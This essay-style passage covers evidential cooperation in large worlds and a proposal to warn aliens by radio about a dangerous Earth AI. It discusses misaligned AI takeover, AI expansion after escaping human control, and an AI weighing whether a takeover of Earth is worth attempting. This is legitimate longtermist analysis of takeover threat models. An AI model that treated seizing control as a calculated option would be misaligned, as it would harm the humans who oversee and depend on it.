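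Suppose red and blue civilizations are equally common and scattered at random, so half of all neighbours are red. Each civilization can give up 1 unit of what it values to leave space for an unknown neighbour, which then gains 1.5 units of what that neighbour values. If only red civilizations leave space, each gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.75 on average, so leaving space isn't worthwhile. If blue civilizations leave space too, each red one gets back 1.5 units. A red civilization that sees its own choice as strong evidence of what both kinds will do should therefore leave space, even if it doesn't care about blue values. Preventing a misaligned AI from displacing aliens could be a choice of this kind.

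Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, uses a model to estimate how much this should matter. Let *f* be how much we already value a benefit to a random civilization, compared with the same benefit to our own values. Let *r* be how strongly our choice is evidence about the choices of civilizations with different values, compared with those that share ours. Taking the evidence into account raises the value of helping a random civilization from *f* to

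*f* + (1 − *f*)*r*.

Finnveden's illustrative guesses are 0.18 for *f* and one-third for *r*, leaving out civilizations that misaligned AIs control. With these, the value rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, an increase of two and a half times. He calls the numbers terrible and thinks more careful work would give an increase of between 1.5 and 10 times. In *Implications of ECL*, he says this range depends on his intuition that we would care a bit about alien values anyway. For someone who starts at 0.01, the same evidence would multiply the value by 34, but only to about a third of the value they place on their own goals.

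If we use his guesses for *a*, the ratio of the loss from the AI to the loss from extinction rises from 1.1 to 1.5. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden also expects a modest effect, which he says is unlikely to make preventing extinction from causes other than AI less than half as useful. He would be surprised if we should give random alien values more than half the weight of our own, and aliens probably wouldn't take all the space we left.

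Even so, he describes a trade that civilizations might make. Suppose a civilization shifts some resources so that its risk of AI takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points and its risk of extinction from other causes rises by 0.1001 points. Its total risk is slightly higher, but in the cases where extinction replaces takeover, the region is open to other civilizations. With *m* = 0, the trade is worthwhile if *qa* is above about 0.001.

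The same reasoning might also give us some reason to care about the values of distant misaligned AIs, which would raise *m* and partly cancel the effect. Finnveden thinks this reason is weaker because an AI's mind and circumstances probably resemble ours less than an evolved alien's do, so our choices are poorer evidence about what it will choose.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans or early AIs should change what they do because of this idea. He thinks it plausible that agents' choices are much more strongly correlated with the choices of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In the example above, a red civilization's choice would then be evidence mostly about what other red civilizations do, and they would lose more than they gained by leaving space for others. In Finnveden's model,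 *r* would be close to zero and the value of helping aliens would barely change. How much these correlations differ seems to be the most important question about evidential cooperation, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Agents who agree to cooperate must still settle on a fair compromise without knowing one another's values or circumstances. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. They might compromise by focusing on reducing suffering, because more species may agree about what is bad than about what is wonderful. Finnveden gives an example in which ten times as many agents share our idea of suffering as share our idea of a good future, but our choices are only half as strongly correlated with theirs. Work on reducing suffering would then be worth five times as much as it otherwise would be.

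Evidential cooperation probably matters more for how people design AI than for how they divide funding between AI and pandemics. Developers could try not to make an AI spiteful or unwilling to compromise, and to stop it from making rash commitments before it understands whom it might meet. Finnveden's estimate of 1.5 to 10 times is for such work, which would make an AI treat aliens better even if it had escaped human control.

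In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that advanced civilizations may have norms that bind newcomers. If so, humans may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that follows those norms, and it could be unwise to insist that human norms always prevail. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the argument's assumptions about how superintelligences and aliens think, and why they expand, need better support. Developers today also have no way to find out what any such norms are. Avoiding spite in an AI is easier to justify, because it would help in almost any encounter, including with humans.

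### Warning aliens by radio

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes helping aliens more directly, by using radio transmitters while humans still control them to warn anyone listening that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI. The message would advise aliens never to run programs or build machines from instructions sent from Earth unless they had somehow verified that a misaligned AI was not in control. The warning is meant to keep distant civilizations from being taken over by an AI that sends them a copy of itself, which would travel faster than any spacecraft.

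According to the essay, the warning could benefit humans too. If it slows the AI's expansion, taking over Earth becomes less rewarding, so an AI that saw some risk in a takeover might not attempt one. Humans could also use the message to ask aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well.

In the comments, a defender of the idea considers a civilization in Andromeda. If the warning stops an AI from conquering it by radio, the AI has to send a ship. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the ship takes about 2.8 million years, and the warning reaches the aliens about 280,000 years before it does. That might be enough time to build strong defences.

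However, the warning would account for most of that time only if the aliens didn't otherwise notice the AI expanding. If the launch were visible, a warning sent a year earlier would reach Andromeda only a year before the light from the launch. The warning would help more against a malicious transmission, where arriving a year earlier could be enough, but only if the aliens believed it and distrusted any later message claiming that humans had solved the problem.

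Another commenter argues that hardly any civilization could benefit from the signal. One that was too primitive would not detect it, and one much more advanced than ours would already know about dangerous AI. Humans have had radio for little more than a century. If the period in which a civilization could benefit lasts a thousand years and falls at random within a billion-year span, a given signal has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving during it.

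Distance makes this worse. On the figures from Hanson's model, the nearest expanding civilizations may start at least 370 million light-years apart. That is 3.7 million times as far as a star 100 light-years away, so a signal would arrive about 14 trillion times weaker. If a 300-metre dish could just detect the signal at the nearby star, aliens at the greater distance would need a dish more than a million kilometres across. Supporters reply that distant civilizations able to help may be advanced enough to have enormous receivers, but those civilizations are also the least in need of a warning. A commenter asked for a calculation of what a $50 million transmission to Andromeda could achieve, but nobody supplied one.

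The warning would probably have very little effect on the AI's decision. An AI planning to expand for a billion years would lose less than 0.03 percent of that time if the warning delayed it by 280,000 years. One commenter thought the warning might even make the AI hurry. Others worried that it would reveal Earth's position to hostile aliens. The essay replies that signs of life in Earth's atmosphere have been visible for hundreds of millions of years. That is a good answer for aliens close enough to have looked, but a deliberate signal would also reveal technology.

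The essay concedes that any one message is extremely unlikely to help, but argues that broadcasting is cheap and the possible benefit enormous. That reasoning also applies to the possible harms, which could be just as large and are equally hard to estimate. A warning also can't protect most of what the AI would take, which is mainly galaxies that no one has settled when its probes arrive. Telling aliens to expand faster would gain them no territory if they were already expanding as fast as they could.
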